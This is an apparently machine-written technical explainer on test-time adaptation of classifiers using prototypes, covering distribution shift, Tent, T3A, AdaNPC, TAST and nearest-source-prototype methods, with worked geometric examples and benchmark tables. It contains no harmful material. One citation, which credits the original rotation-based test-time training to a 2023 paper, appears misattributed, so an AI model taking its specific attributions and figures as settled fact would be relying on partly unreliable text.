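# Adapting models at test time by aligning new inputs with learned prototypes: methods, robustness and risks

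## Why do models do worse on local data, and what is test-time adaptation?

Test-time adaptation methods change a trained model, or how it makes decisions, while it is in use. They use only the unlabelled inputs that arrive where the model is used (the local data). They aim to recover the accuracy a model loses when those inputs differ from the labelled examples it was trained on (the source data). Many of these methods use prototypes, which are reference points that represent a class or a cluster of similar cases, and bring each new input and its prototype closer together.

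The drop in performance can be large. *Development, deployment, and continuous monitoring of a machine learning model* (Lam, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes Vent.io, a network built from 26,045 intensive-care stays at UC San Diego. Every hour, it estimates whether a patient will need mechanical ventilation within the next 24 hours. Its performance was measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking. Vent.io reached 0.908 at UC San Diego but 0.73 on 35,534 stays from MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital records. *Adaptive Test-Time Training for Predicting Need for Invasive Mechanical Ventilation* (Lu and Nemati, 2025), by two members of the same team, later reported the drop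 as approximately 12%, but the published values differ by 0.18, or about a fifth of the original AUC.

Lam and colleagues retrained the model on MIMIC-IV patients whose outcomes they knew, which brought its AUC back to 0.873. For ventilation, such labels appear in the record within a day or so. Labels take more work in other fields, such as blood cell classification, where someone has to examine and identify every cell.

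One of the steepest recorded drops also involved blood cells. In *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, Sharma and Tapadiva (2026) trained a simple classifier on top of each of 15 frozen, pretrained image networks, using images of white blood cells from a single collection. They measured performance with macro-F1, which combines missed cells and false alarms for each cell type, then averages across types so that rare ones count as much as common ones. All 15 scored between 0.98 and 0.997 on held-out images from the same collection. On three outside collections, one of them photographed with a smartphone on a microscope, macro-F1 fell by 34 to 72%. The scores on the original collection may be somewhat too high, because the data were split by image and cells from one patient could appear in both the training and test sets.

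Accuracy on the home data was also a poor guide to which network would do well on outside data. DinoBloom-L, a network built for blood cells, ranked first of 15 on the home data but tenth on the collection that differed most, scoring 0.552 against the leader's 0.704. DinoBloom's training images included all three outside collections, but this did not prevent the drop when the classifier was fitted on the home data.

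The stated probabilities became less accurate, as did the answers. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. It is commonly measured by the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. In the audit, this error rose from 0.004 on home data to 0.35 on outside data. Rescaling the confidence with a factor fitted on home data only reduced the error to 0.32. A factor fitted with local labels reduced it to 0.07, but those labels are unavailable in this setting.

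### Kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is any difference in statistics between the source data and the local data. Here, x is an input and y is its label. Three aspects of the data distribution can change, and they require different remedies.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the probability of each label given an input, p(y | x), stays the same. For example, a hospital's new slide scanner might make the same lymphocyte look bluer and sharper than before.

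The class frequencies p(y) may also change, which is called label shift. In the San Diego data, 5.1% of stays ended in ventilation, compared with 15.4% in MIMIC-IV. Part of that gap probably comes from record-keeping, as Lam and colleagues point out. MIMIC-IV has no ventilation measurements from ordinary wards, so they could not exclude patients who were already on a ventilator before reaching intensive care.

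The hardest case is a change in the relation between input and label, p(y | x), often called concept shift. Suppose one hospital intubates early and another first tries high-flow nasal oxygen. Patients with identical blood gases and breathing rates then have different chances of being on a ventilator tomorrow at the two hospitals. Unlabelled inputs cannot reveal this difference. The hospitals could have the same p(x), and a method that uses only x would then treat them alike. Lu and Nemati list clinical practice, along with patient populations and record systems, among the reasons hospital data differ, so concept shift is a real concern for medical models.

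### Embeddings and prototypes

Most classification networks have two parts. The encoder turns an input x into an embedding f(x), a list of often several hundred numbers. The classifier head then scores each class, usually by comparing the embedding with that class's weight vector. Training brings embeddings of the same class close together.

A prototype makes use of that arrangement directly. The standard recipe comes from *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (2017), a method for learning new classes from a handful of examples. For a class c with N_c labelled examples, the prototype is the mean of their embeddings:

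p_c = (1/N_c) Σ f(x_i), summed over the examples x_i of class c.

A new input then gets the class of the nearest prototype. To obtain probabilities, one passes the closeness to each prototype through a softmax, which makes the values positive and lets them add up to one. The 2017 method used distances. With cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, the rule reads:

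P(c | x) = exp(cos(f(x), p_c)/τ) / Σ_k exp(cos(f(x), p_k)/τ).

The temperature τ sets how strongly the probabilities depend on differences in similarity. If an input has similarities of 0.8 and 0.6 to two classes, the nearer class gets 55% of the probability at τ = 1 and 88% at τ = 0.1. The chosen class is the same in both cases, so a badly set τ can ruin calibration without reducing accuracy.

Developers compute or learn a source prototype from source data and store it before deployment. A pseudo-prototype is computed during use from local inputs and pseudo-labels, which are the model's own predictions treated as if they were correct.

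In the blood-cell audit, two of the DinoBloom networks recognised only 16 to 20% of lymphocytes from outside the training collection and mistook the rest for neutrophils. A general-purpose network, DINOv2-B, still recognised 82%. Artificial changes of stain colour did not reproduce the failure. The largest measurable difference between the collections was in the average of each number in the embedding. The whole cloud of points had moved while the classifier stayed the same, which helps explain the errors.

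An obvious fix is to subtract the local average instead of the source average. Sharma and Tapadiva tried this, and it helped when the batches contained a balanced mix of cell types. When the batches matched the proportions of a real blood count, where neutrophils dominate, it lowered macro-F1 by 0.07 because the batch average lay close to the neutrophils. They then used pseudo-labels to compute a mean for each cell type, effectively a pseudo-prototype, and subtracted the unweighted average of those means. This version raised the average score in all 18 combinations of collection and class mix they tried, by 0.059 overall, a modest gain compared with the losses it was meant to reverse.

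### Neighbouring approaches

Research approaches to distribution shift differ mainly in when they address it. Domain generalisation does so only during training. Developers try to build a model that will work well anywhere, and the model never adjusts to local data.

Offline source-free domain adaptation starts from a trained model and a complete, unlabelled local dataset. It makes several passes over the dataset before making its predictions. SHOT, a widely copied example, freezes the classifier head and retrains the encoder, using the nearest local class centre to assign pseudo-labels. Liang, He and Tan (2023), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts*, count this as a branch of test-time adaptation in a wide sense. In the narrower and more common sense, the model has to make predictions while inputs are still arriving. It sees each batch once, and what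 it learned from earlier batches can carry over to later ones. For safety, some methods restore the original weights after every input or batch, so nothing carries over.

Test-time training also adapts the model during use, but developers must prepare for it by adding an auxiliary task that requires no human labels, with its own small head on the shared encoder. *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes the original version, in which the task was to predict how far an image had been rotated. Training minimises the sum of the main loss and the auxiliary loss. In use, some update steps first adjust the encoder to lower the auxiliary loss on the new input, and the main head then classifies the new embedding. A hospital that buys a finished model without an auxiliary head cannot add test-time training later unless it has the training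 data. The updates can also make the encoder worse at diagnosis while improving its ability to judge rotation.

### Tent

*Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) adapts a model by making its predictions more confident, which requires neither source data nor an auxiliary task. Nearly every later paper compares its own method with this one. Tent measures uncertainty by the entropy of the prediction, H = −Σ P(c | x) log P(c | x). For two classes, H is 0.69 when the probabilities are 50% each, 0.33 when they are 90% and 10%, and zero when the prediction is certain.

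Tent changes only the normalisation layers. For each channel of the signal inside the network, these layers subtract a mean μ, divide by a standard deviation σ, then multiply by a learned scale γ and add a learned shift β.

1. Discard the values of μ and σ that the network stored during training, and freeze every weight except γ and β. These make up less than 1% of the parameters.
2. When a batch of local inputs arrives, compute a fresh μ and σ from that batch in each layer, and make the predictions.
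3. Compute the entropy of the predictions, and move γ and β a small step in the direction that lowers it.
4. Go on to the next batch. The step in γ and β comes after the current predictions, so it affects only later ones.

Wang and colleagues chose entropy because, on corrupted images, predictions with low entropy were more often right, and entropy rose with the strength of the corruption. But the objective contains no information about which class is correct. It strengthens whichever class is already ahead, which is useful when the model is mostly right to begin with. For a single input, the objective can be minimized trivially by giving all the probability to the leading class. They relied on the batch to guard against this, since all its inputs share one γ and one β per channel.

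They tested Tent on what have become the standard benchmarks. CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C start from the test or validation images of well-known photo collections with 10, 100 and 1,000 classes. Each copy carries one of 15 corruptions, such as noise, blur, fog or JPEG compression, at one of five strengths. At the greatest strength, Wang and colleagues report these error rates:

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
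|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 40.8% | 67.2% |
| Test-time training | 17.5% | 45.0% |
| Fresh μ and σ only | 17.3% | 42.6% |
| Pseudo-labels | 15.7% | 41.2% |
| Tent | 14.3% | 37.3% |

Most of the gain comes from step 2. On CIFAR-10-C, fresh statistics cut error by 23.5 points and the entropy steps cut it by another 3. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in a different network, whose accuracy on CIFAR-10-C rose from 57.5% to 78.0% with fresh statistics alone. The effect varied widely by type of corruption. Accuracy rose from 25.8% to 66.2% under Gaussian noise but fell from 73.1% to 71.4% under JPEG compression. The entropy steps matter more on ImageNet-C, where Tent had 44.0% error, compared with 49.9% for fresh statistics alone.

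Tent can also make a model less accurate, because sharpening predictions does not help when most of the top predictions are wrong. When Wang and colleagues trained a network on MNIST (handwritten digits) and tested it on SVHN (photographed house numbers), Tent raised its error rate from 71.3% to 79.8%.

Many comparisons include Tent and three of its successors. EATA, from *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2022), skips inputs whose predictions are very uncertain or similar to earlier ones, and it penalises changes to weights that matter for source data. SAR (Niu and colleagues, 2023) also skips uncertain inputs, looks for weights where small changes barely affect the entropy, and resets the model when entropy becomes suspiciously low. CoTTA, from *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (2022), trains on predictions averaged over past weights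 and over altered copies of the input, and it repeatedly restores a small random subset of the weights to their source values.

### Other benchmarks and measures

Corruptions are artificial, and the blood-cell audit suggests that artificial changes may miss what goes wrong between real laboratories. A second group of benchmarks therefore uses collections of different kinds of images. The best known, PACS, shows the same object classes as photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. Researchers train on some of these domains and test on the others. The order in which images arrive also matters. When Zhang and colleagues tested a PACS model trained on photographs with images grouped by class, adapting it with statistics from the new images reduced its accuracy from 50.9% to 22.6%.

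Medical studies usually report AUC, which depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every predicted risk would make the probabilities badly wrong but leave the AUC unchanged. The Brier score detects such errors because it is the mean of (q − y)², where q is the predicted probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A prediction of 0.9 for a patient who never needed the ventilator has a squared error of 0.81.

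Brier scores are also hard to compare between datasets with different outcome rates. A model that gives every patient the average risk, and so can't distinguish between them, would score 0.048 in San Diego, where the outcome rate is 5.1%, and 0.130 in MIMIC-IV, where it is 15.4%. A higher Brier score at a second hospital may therefore only reflect a more common outcome, so it should be compared with the score of this baseline model.

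### What moves?

When a new embedding lies too far from the prototype of its true class, a method can bring the two closer by moving the prototype, changing the encoder, or altering the input before it enters the network. Moving the prototype takes little computation and leaves the network unchanged, but it assumes that local embeddings still form clusters by class. Changing the encoder can correct more, but a bad change also harms predictions on later inputs. Altering the input leaves the model unchanged, but it adds delay and may remove details needed for classification. In *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) advise operators to choose the smallest change that handles the shift they expect, and to avoid large lasting updates when feedback is poor or the updates can't be undone.

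## How can prototypes be adjusted to local data without retraining the network?

One way to use prototypes after deployment is to keep the encoder fixed and replace only the network's last layer. *Test-Time Classifier Adjustment Module for Model-Agnostic Domain Generalization* (Iwasawa and Matsuo, 2021) proposed the best-known method of this kind, T3A (test-time template adjuster).

The weight vectors in that layer work as templates: an input gets the class whose vector has the largest dot product with its embedding. Training put these templates where the source data needed them. T3A replaces them with pseudo-prototypes, as follows:

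1. For each class k, start a support set S_k that contains only the class's weight vector, scaled to length 1.
2. When an input x arrives, compute its embedding z, let the original classifier predict a class, and add z, also scaled to length 1, to the support set of that class.
3. In each support set, keep the M members with the lowest prediction entropy under the original classifier.
4. Average the members of each set to get its centroid c_k, and give x the class with the largest dot product z · c_k.

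The printed formula for step 3 uses the M-th largest entropy as its cut-off, but the step's stated purpose is to remove unreliable members, so it must keep those with the lowest entropy. M is the only setting. Iwasawa and Matsuo tried values from 1 to 100, as well as no limit, and chose among them by accuracy on held-out source data. T3A computes no gradients and runs the encoder once per input, so it needs little more computation than ordinary prediction.

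Step 2 assigns pseudo-labels with the original classifier, no matter how many inputs have arrived. This limits the damage from a misplaced prototype, because the prototype is never used to label later inputs. But more data will not help if the original classifier puts most of a class in the wrong set.

### A worked example

Suppose there are two classes and all embeddings lie on a circle of radius 1, so an angle describes each one. The template of class 1 is at 0°, the point (1, 0), and the template of class 2 is at 90°, the point (0, 1). The decision boundary is at 45°.

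Three local inputs arrive at 30°, 35° and 40°. The classifier assigns all three to class 1, and M is large enough to keep them. The centroid of class 1 becomes the average of four points:

c_1 = ¼ [(1, 0) + (0.866, 0.500) + (0.819, 0.574) + (0.766, 0.643)] ≈ (0.863, 0.429).

Class 2 has no new members, so c_2 is still (0, 1). An embedding at angle θ is on the boundary when its two dot products are equal:

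0.863 cos θ + 0.429 sin θ = sin θ, which gives tan θ ≈ 1.51 and θ ≈ 56.5°.

An input at 50° was previously assigned to class 2 but is now assigned to class 1, which scores 0.883 against 0.766 for class 2. In the full algorithm the scores are much closer, because step 2 first adds this input to the support set of class 2. This pulls the class 2 centroid toward the input and raises the class 2 score to 0.8830, just below the 0.8833 of class 1.

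If the three inputs belong to class 1, the shift has moved that class toward class 2, and T3A is right to move the boundary the same way. If they belong to class 2, the embeddings and entropies are the same, so T3A still moves the boundary to 56.5°, when it should have moved below 30°. The three inputs remain misclassified, and so is an input from class 2 at 50° that the original classifier got right. With the true labels, the centroid of class 2 would have been (0.613, 0.679) and the boundary 29.7°, which puts all three inputs on the correct side.

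The entropy filter helps only if wrong pseudo-labels tend to have higher entropy than correct ones. The example also shows that the model's answer for an input depends on the inputs that came before it. Iwasawa and Matsuo list this as a drawback because it makes the model's behaviour hard to test in advance.

### How much T3A helps

Iwasawa and Matsuo tested T3A on PACS and three similar benchmarks. VLCS has five classes from four photo collections, OfficeHome has 65 kinds of object in four styles, and TerraIncognita has wild animals photographed by fixed cameras at four locations. In each test they trained on three domains and used the fourth as local data. With ResNet-50, a standard image network, they measured these accuracies:

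| Benchmark | No adaptation | T3A |
|---|---|---|
| VLCS | 77.7% | 80.0% |
| PACS | 83.6% | 85.3% |
| OfficeHome | 66.4% | 68.3% |
| TerraIncognita | 46.5% | 47.0% |
| Average | 68.6% | 70.1% |

T3A raised average accuracy by 0.6 to 2.2 points on each of ten networks, a consistent but small gain. Without adaptation, replacing ResNet-50 with the best of the ten raised average accuracy from 67.3% to 75.1%, about five times as much as T3A added to ResNet-50. The result on PACS also depends on the baseline, since an earlier study had reported 85.5% for the same type of network without adaptation. On TerraIncognita, T3A lowered accuracy when the networks kept their batch normalisation layers, from 41.7% to 39.5% with ResNet-18 and from 45.8% to 44.6% with ResNet-50.

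Lee, Pradeepkumar and Sun (2026) tested T3A on recordings of brain activity rather than images. In *Test-Time Adaptation for EEG Foundation Models*, they compared it with Tent and SHOT using balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class. Only T3A improved balanced accuracy on average in all three settings: familiar datasets, new datasets, and recordings from sensors in the ear. Its largest average gain was 18.9 points, in detecting epileptic seizures. But all three methods lowered performance on TUAB, a dataset for telling normal recordings from abnormal ones.

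Results for speech were also mixed. In *Test-Time Adaptation for Speech Emotion Recognition*, Dong, Jia and Dang (2026) found that T3A made no difference when a model met new speakers from the collection it was trained on. When a model trained on one collection, IEMOCAP, had to classify recordings from another, RAVDESS, T3A raised accuracy from 37.8% to 43.8%, the best result of 11 methods. When the model was trained on RAVDESS and tested on IEMOCAP, T3A raised accuracy by 0.2 points.

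### The geometry of nearest-prototype decisions

In *TTVD*, Lei, Ma and colleagues (2024) describe these methods with Voronoi diagrams. A Voronoi diagram divides a space into cells, one for each of a set of points called sites, so that each cell contains everything closer to its own site than to any other. If the sites are prototypes, an embedding is assigned the class of the cell it lands in. The border between two cells consists of points equally far from both sites, so it is a straight line in two dimensions and a flat hyperplane in an embedding space with hundreds of dimensions.

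A power diagram also gives each site μ_k a weight v_k. It assigns z to the site with the smallest value of ‖z − μ_k‖² − v_k², so a larger weight pushes the border away from the site. Every linear classifier is a power diagram. To see this, let w_k be the weight vector of class k and b_k its bias, the constant added to its score. Put the site at w_k/2 and set v_k² = b_k + ‖w_k‖²/4. Then

‖z − w_k/2‖² − v_k² = ‖z‖² − (w_k · z + b_k).

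Since ‖z‖² is the same for every class, the site with the smallest value belongs to the class with the highest score.

T3A uses the same rule with c_k in place of w_k and no bias, so its boundaries are also flat. Their position depends on the lengths of the centroids as well as their directions. An average of unit vectors that point in different directions is shorter than 1, and in the example c_1 has a length of 0.964. The dot product puts the boundary at 56.5°, while cosine similarity, which ignores length, would put it at 58.2°, halfway between the directions of the two centroids. T3A therefore places the boundary between a scattered class and a compact one closer to the scattered class.

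Cells with flat borders are convex, meaning that a straight line between two points in a cell never leaves it. If a class forms two clusters with another class between them, one prototype per class cannot classify all three clusters correctly. More detailed statistics do not necessarily remove this restriction. ADAPT, from *Backpropagation-Free Test-Time Adaptation via Probabilistic Gaussian Alignment* (2025), estimates a mean for each class and one covariance matrix for all classes, which describes how widely embeddings spread in each direction. The matrix lets the borders tilt to fit this spread, but they stay flat because all classes share it.

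TTVD uses source data to compute four sites for each class, one for each of four image rotations, and combines the distances to them, which allows curved borders between classes. It also updates the network itself, with gradient steps that make the distance-based predictions more certain. On CIFAR-10-C, its error was 28.4% with one site per class, 22.7% with four, and 20.5% when the sites also had weights. Refreshing the normalisation statistics alone gave 27.5%, so the one-site version had no advantage. Some of the improvement may come from training, since Lei and colleagues trained their network to recognise rotated images.

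### Using neighbours instead of a single centre

A class can also have as many prototypes as it has examples. *AdaNPC* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) stores the embeddings of the source data with their true labels. It classifies a new input by a vote among the k nearest stored embeddings, weighted by cosine similarity. If the prediction is confident enough, it adds the new embedding and its pseudo-label to the memory. Each class then covers many small regions, which together can take almost any shape.

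Across five benchmarks, AdaNPC averaged 72.7% accuracy, compared with 71.3% without adaptation. It beat T3A by 1.0 to 1.2 points on four of them. Its advantage was much larger when the local data changed gradually. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on handwritten digits and then tested it on digits rotated progressively further, up to 75°. At 75°, AdaNPC was more than 50% ahead of the unadapted model, because digits stored at one angle could serve as neighbours for those at the next. T3A was hardly better than no adaptation at that angle and had lost accuracy on the original digits, which AdaNPC avoided by never deleting source examples.

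The drawback is that the source embeddings and labels must be supplied with the model, whereas T3A needs only the classifier's weights. A hospital might be unable to share even the embeddings of its patients' data. Storing the embeddings can also take a lot of memory. Zhang and colleagues calculated 2.44 GB for the 1.28 million images of ImageNet, at 2,048 bytes each. At 32-bit precision, 2,048 bytes hold only 512 numbers, but a ResNet-50 embedding has 2,048 numbers and would need four times the space.

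They also derived an upper bound on how much worse AdaNPC can perform than the best possible classifier for the local data. The bound assumes that the source and local embeddings overlap and that class probabilities change smoothly across the embedding space. Under covariate shift, it falls to zero as the number of source examples, n, grows. But one of its terms shrinks only as (log n / n)^(1/d), where d is the number of dimensions. Ignoring constants, this term is still 0.98 with a million examples and 512 dimensions, so the bound guarantees little in practice.

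Under concept shift, the bound gains a term for the largest difference between the source and local probabilities of a class. Zhang and colleagues show that this term shrinks as local examples replace source examples among the neighbours. This result requires the stored local labels to be correct, but AdaNPC uses its own predictions as those labels, and they may be wrong.

Jang, Chung and Chung (2022) describe TAST in *Test-Time Adaptation via Self-Training with Nearest Neighbor Information*. The method keeps the encoder frozen and trains only 20 small modules placed on top of it. Each module starts with random weights and shortens the embedding, from 512 numbers to 128 for ResNet-18. For each new input, TAST looks up between one and eight of the nearest embeddings stored in support sets like those of T3A. Every module classifies these neighbours by their closest prototype, and the share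 of neighbours in each class becomes the input's pseudo-label. One or three gradient steps then bring the module's prediction for the input closer to that pseudo-label. The final answer averages the neighbours' class probabilities over all the modules.

On the four benchmarks that Iwasawa and Matsuo used, ResNet-18 had an average accuracy of 64.22% without adaptation, 65.38% with T3A and 66.39% with TAST. TAST's gain over T3A was 1.01 points with ResNet-18 and 0.69 points with ResNet-50. More than half of the ResNet-18 gain came from TerraIncognita, where T3A had done slightly worse than no adaptation. Both methods had standard deviations of 0.4 to 1.5 points across random seeds on single benchmarks, so an average gain of one point is modest.

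Both parts of TAST contributed. Using neighbours without modules gave 65.81%. Adding a single module lowered this to 65.28%, just below T3A, because the module's random starting weights reduce performance. Averaging over 20 modules more than offset this drop.

### What adjusting the classifier cannot do

Iwasawa and Matsuo also retrained only the last layer with local labels, which raised accuracy on VLCS from 72.5% to 82.9%, close to the 84.7% from retraining the whole network. The frozen embeddings still separated the classes fairly well, and the lack of labels was the main obstacle.

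Image corruptions are a different matter. Jang and colleagues measured these error rates at the highest strength of corruption, including a variant called TAST-BN that trains the normalisation layers instead of added modules:

| Method | What changes | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | Nothing | 29.1% | 60.4% |
| T3A | Prototypes | 26.7% | 58.3% |
| TAST | Prototypes and added modules | 26.6% | 60.7% |
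| Tent | Normalisation layers | 14.0% | 39.0% |
| TAST-BN | Normalisation layers and prototypes | 13.1% | 37.8% |

Adaptation barely helped when the encoder was frozen, while changing the normalisation layers cut the error on CIFAR-10-C by more than half. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) reports the same pattern for CLIP, a model that links images and text. Prototype updates did well on natural shifts, and normalisation-layer updates were much stronger on corruptions.

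Part of the reason is that a shift can mix the classes together in the embedding space. Suppose that blur gives cats and dogs the same range of embeddings. No choice of prototypes can then separate them, and neither can a vote among neighbours or a module that receives only the embedding. For two equally common classes with densities p_1(z) and p_2(z), the lowest error that any rule based on z can reach is

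½ ∫ min(p_1(z), p_2(z)) dz.

This is zero when the classes do not overlap and 50% when they coincide. The blurred pictures may still contain enough detail to tell the animals apart, so changing the encoder can reduce overlap that no later step can remove.

But a poor result from T3A does not prove that the classes have mixed. *NEO* (Murphy, Danilowski and colleagues, 2025) compares T3A with a simpler correction that subtracts the average local embedding from each input's embedding. This moves all the cells of the diagram by the same amount and requires no pseudo-labels. On ImageNet-C, with 512 images per corruption, accuracy was 55.6% without adaptation, 55.2% with T3A and 59.2% with NEO. On images with reduced contrast, T3A lowered accuracy from 32.6% to 27.5%, while NEO raised it to 58.2%.

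Both methods used the same frozen encoder, so the embeddings must have retained much of the information about the classes. T3A was unlikely to recover it because about two thirds of its pseudo-labels were wrong and it had only about 500 images for 1,000 classes. NEO used every image to estimate a single average. As in the blood-cell audit, that average is reliable only when the mix of classes does not distort it.

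Murphy and colleagues also divided each embedding's movement into a part shared by all inputs, a part shared by its class, and an individual remainder. For Gaussian noise, the average cosine similarity between the noisy and clean embeddings of the same image was −0.44. Removing the part shared by all inputs raised it to 0.51, and also removing the class part raised it to 0.64. They needed the clean images and true labels to calculate this, so no deployed method could match it exactly. Moving prototypes cannot correct the individual remainder because it differs between images of the same class.

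The alternative is to keep the decision regions fixed and change the encoder so that embeddings return to them. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (Hwang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) does this with a fixed target point for each class.

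## How are new embeddings pulled toward stored training prototypes?

To move local embeddings back into the regions that a trained classifier associates with each class, a method needs the locations of those regions. It can get them before deployment by computing one prototype per class from the source data. *Improving Test-Time Adaptation via Shift-agnostic Weight Regularization and Nearest Source Prototypes* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2022) keeps these prototypes fixed while adapting all the network's weights. The preparation stage requires labelled source data, but the adaptation stage requires only local inputs.

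### Preparation with source data

Choi and colleagues start from a finished model and do not retrain it. They build the prototypes as follows:

1. Freeze the model and attach a small extra network, the projector, to the encoder. It turns the embedding f(x) into a second embedding z of 512 numbers.
2. Set the prototype q_k of each class to the z of its first source example, and update it with every further example: q_k ← 0.99 q_k + 0.01 z.
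3. Compute class probabilities for each example with the softmax over cosine similarities, using z, the prototypes and a temperature τ of 0.1.
4. Train the projector to give the true class a high probability, both for the example and for a copy with altered colours, blur, cropping or flipping. Continue for 20 passes over the source data.

The projector changes during training, so embeddings from early passes no longer match what it produces later. The moving average in step 2 gradually reduces the weight of these older embeddings in the prototype. With a factor of 0.99, an example's weight halves after about 69 further updates.

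The projector helps on some tasks but not others. With ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100-C, error was 35.65% with the projector and 36.34% without it. A projector trained without altered copies gave 37.88%, worse than no projector. On CIFAR-10-C, all three networks did slightly better without a projector, and the main results for that benchmark don't use one.

The preparation stage also produces a penalty for each layer, which later limits how fast that layer can change. Choi and colleagues take 1,024 source images and make a copy of each with distorted colours and blur. They compute the gradient of the classification loss for the original and for the copy, then measure the cosine similarity between the two gradients in every layer. A high average similarity s_l means that the distortion hardly affects how layer l would need to change. Such a layer gets a high penalty:

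w_l = ν(s_l)²,

where ν rescales the similarities so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. About 256 images are enough for a stable result. The penalties do assume that real shifts resemble colour changes and blur, which the blood-cell audit gives reason to doubt.

### The loss during use

When a batch of local inputs arrives, the model first makes its predictions. It then takes a gradient step on all its weights to lower this loss:

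L = 0.2 · mean H(p_i) − 0.25 · H(p̄)
 + 0.8 · mean H(u_i) − 0.25 · H(ū)
 + 0.1 · mean CE(u_i, u_i′)
 + 250 · Σ_l w_l ‖θ_l − θ_l*‖².

Here p_i is the original classifier's prediction for input i, u_i is the prediction from the prototypes, and p̄ and ū are their averages over the batch. H is entropy, and θ_l stands for the weights of layer l.

Lowering the entropy H(u_i) makes the prototype prediction more confident, which the encoder can achieve by moving the embedding toward its nearest prototype. On its own, this could put every input in the same class. Raising H(ū) counteracts this by favouring an even spread of predictions across the classes in each batch, but this can do harm when the classes are unevenly represented in the local data. The cross-entropy CE(u_i, u_i′) = −Σ_k u_ik log u′_ik is a self-supervised term that brings the prediction for an altered copy of the input, u_i′, into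 line with the prediction for the original.

The last line applies the layer penalties. Its reference point θ* is the weights from the previous update, so it limits how fast the model changes but does not tie it to its source weights. In plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001, a layer with w_l = 1 undoes half of its previous step, while a layer with w_l = 0 moves freely. Choi and colleagues also tried fixing θ* at the source weights, which would limit total drift, but error on CIFAR-100-C rose from 35.65% to 37.00%.

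The prototypes influence only the training signal. The original classifier still makes the final prediction, because it was more accurate than the prototypes in every test, by 0.04 to 2.8 points.

### The same pull, right and wrong

Suppose that embeddings lie on a circle and that the prototypes of classes 1 and 2 are at 0° and 90°, with τ = 0.1. A shift has moved an input from class 1 to 40°. Its cosine similarities are 0.766 to prototype 1 and 0.643 to prototype 2, so

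P(1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(0.766 − 0.643)/0.1)) ≈ 0.77.

The entropy of this prediction is 0.53. If the encoder changes so that the embedding moves to 30°, P(1) rises to 0.97 and entropy falls to 0.12. The prediction was right, and it now has a larger margin against further shifts.

Another input from class 1 has moved further, to 50°. By symmetry, it gets a probability of 0.77 for class 2 and the same entropy of 0.53. Moving the embedding to 60° raises the probability of class 2 to 0.97 and lowers the entropy to 0.12. The loss falls by the same amount as before, but the model is now highly confident in the wrong class.

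The strength of the pull follows from the derivative of entropy with respect to the angle:

dH/dθ = P(1) P(2) · (cos θ − sin θ)(cos θ + sin θ) / τ².

The pull is zero on the boundary at 45° and strongest about six degrees to either side. At 30° it is 40% of its value at 40°, and at 10° it is less than 1% of that value. Inputs just beside the boundary, where a wrong class is most likely, therefore influence the encoder most.

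The term for the batch average does not prevent this. If two inputs from class 1 lie at 40° and 50°, their average prediction is 50% for each class, which already has the highest possible entropy. The self-supervised term makes altered copies match the prediction, whether it is right or wrong.

Yet the method can correct some errors, because all inputs share the encoder's weights and their embeddings move together. Suppose the weights can only rotate class 1 as a whole, with seven of its embeddings at 40° and three at 50°. The individual pulls are equally strong, so the seven outweigh the three and all ten turn toward 0°. Once the three have passed 45°, the loss pulls them toward 0° too. If three were at 40° and seven at 50°, all ten would turn toward class 2, and the three correct predictions would become wrong. Prototypes make the target more specific than Tent's, but the method still relies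 on most of the uncertain predictions being right.

### How much the prototypes contribute

Choi and colleagues measured these error rates at the greatest strength of corruption:

| Benchmark | Network | No adaptation | Tent | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | ResNet-50 | 29.1% | 14.0% | 12.5% |
| CIFAR-10-C | WideResNet-28-10 | 43.5% | 18.6% | 15.7% |
| CIFAR-100-C | ResNet-50 | 60.4% | 39.5% | 35.7% |
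| ImageNet-C | ResNet-50 | 93.3% | 66.6% | 64.4% |

They then added the parts one by one, with ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100-C. In this table, "main loss" means entropy minimisation and batch-average entropy with the original classifier only:

| Parts of the loss | Learning rate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Main loss | 0.001 | 75.70% |
| Main loss | 0.0001 | 39.44% |
| Main loss and prototypes | 0.0001 | 37.55% |
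| Main loss and layer penalty | 0.001 | 37.76% |
| Main loss, layer penalty and prototype entropy | 0.001 | 35.80% |
| All of these and altered copies | 0.001 | 35.65% |

The prototypes lowered error by 1.89 points without the layer penalty and by 2.11 points with it. Nearly all of this comes from the entropy terms, since the altered copies contributed only 0.15 points. Choi and colleagues also replaced the prototype terms with FixMatch, an established method that trains on agreement between altered copies. FixMatch improved on the layer penalty alone by at most 0.13 points, so the gain seems to come from the prototypes. But the gain is small compared with the 21-point difference between the unadapted model and the model adapted with the main loss at a suitable learning rate.

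The layer penalty makes the choice of learning rate less critical. Without it, a rate ten times too high left the model worse than no adaptation. The same happened in a test where a network assigned every pixel of a street scene to a class and was scored on the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over classes. The network scored 44.4% without adaptation. At the highest of three learning rates, adaptation gave 7.3% without the penalty and 53.7% with it, while at the lowest rate the two scores were within a point. An operator without labels cannot tune the learning rate on local data, so this tolerance may matter more than the gain in accuracy. However, the strength of the penalty also has to be set. Choi and colleagues used 250 on the CIFAR benchmarks and 3,000 on ImageNet-C, and reducing it to 10 on CIFAR-100-C raised error to 53%.

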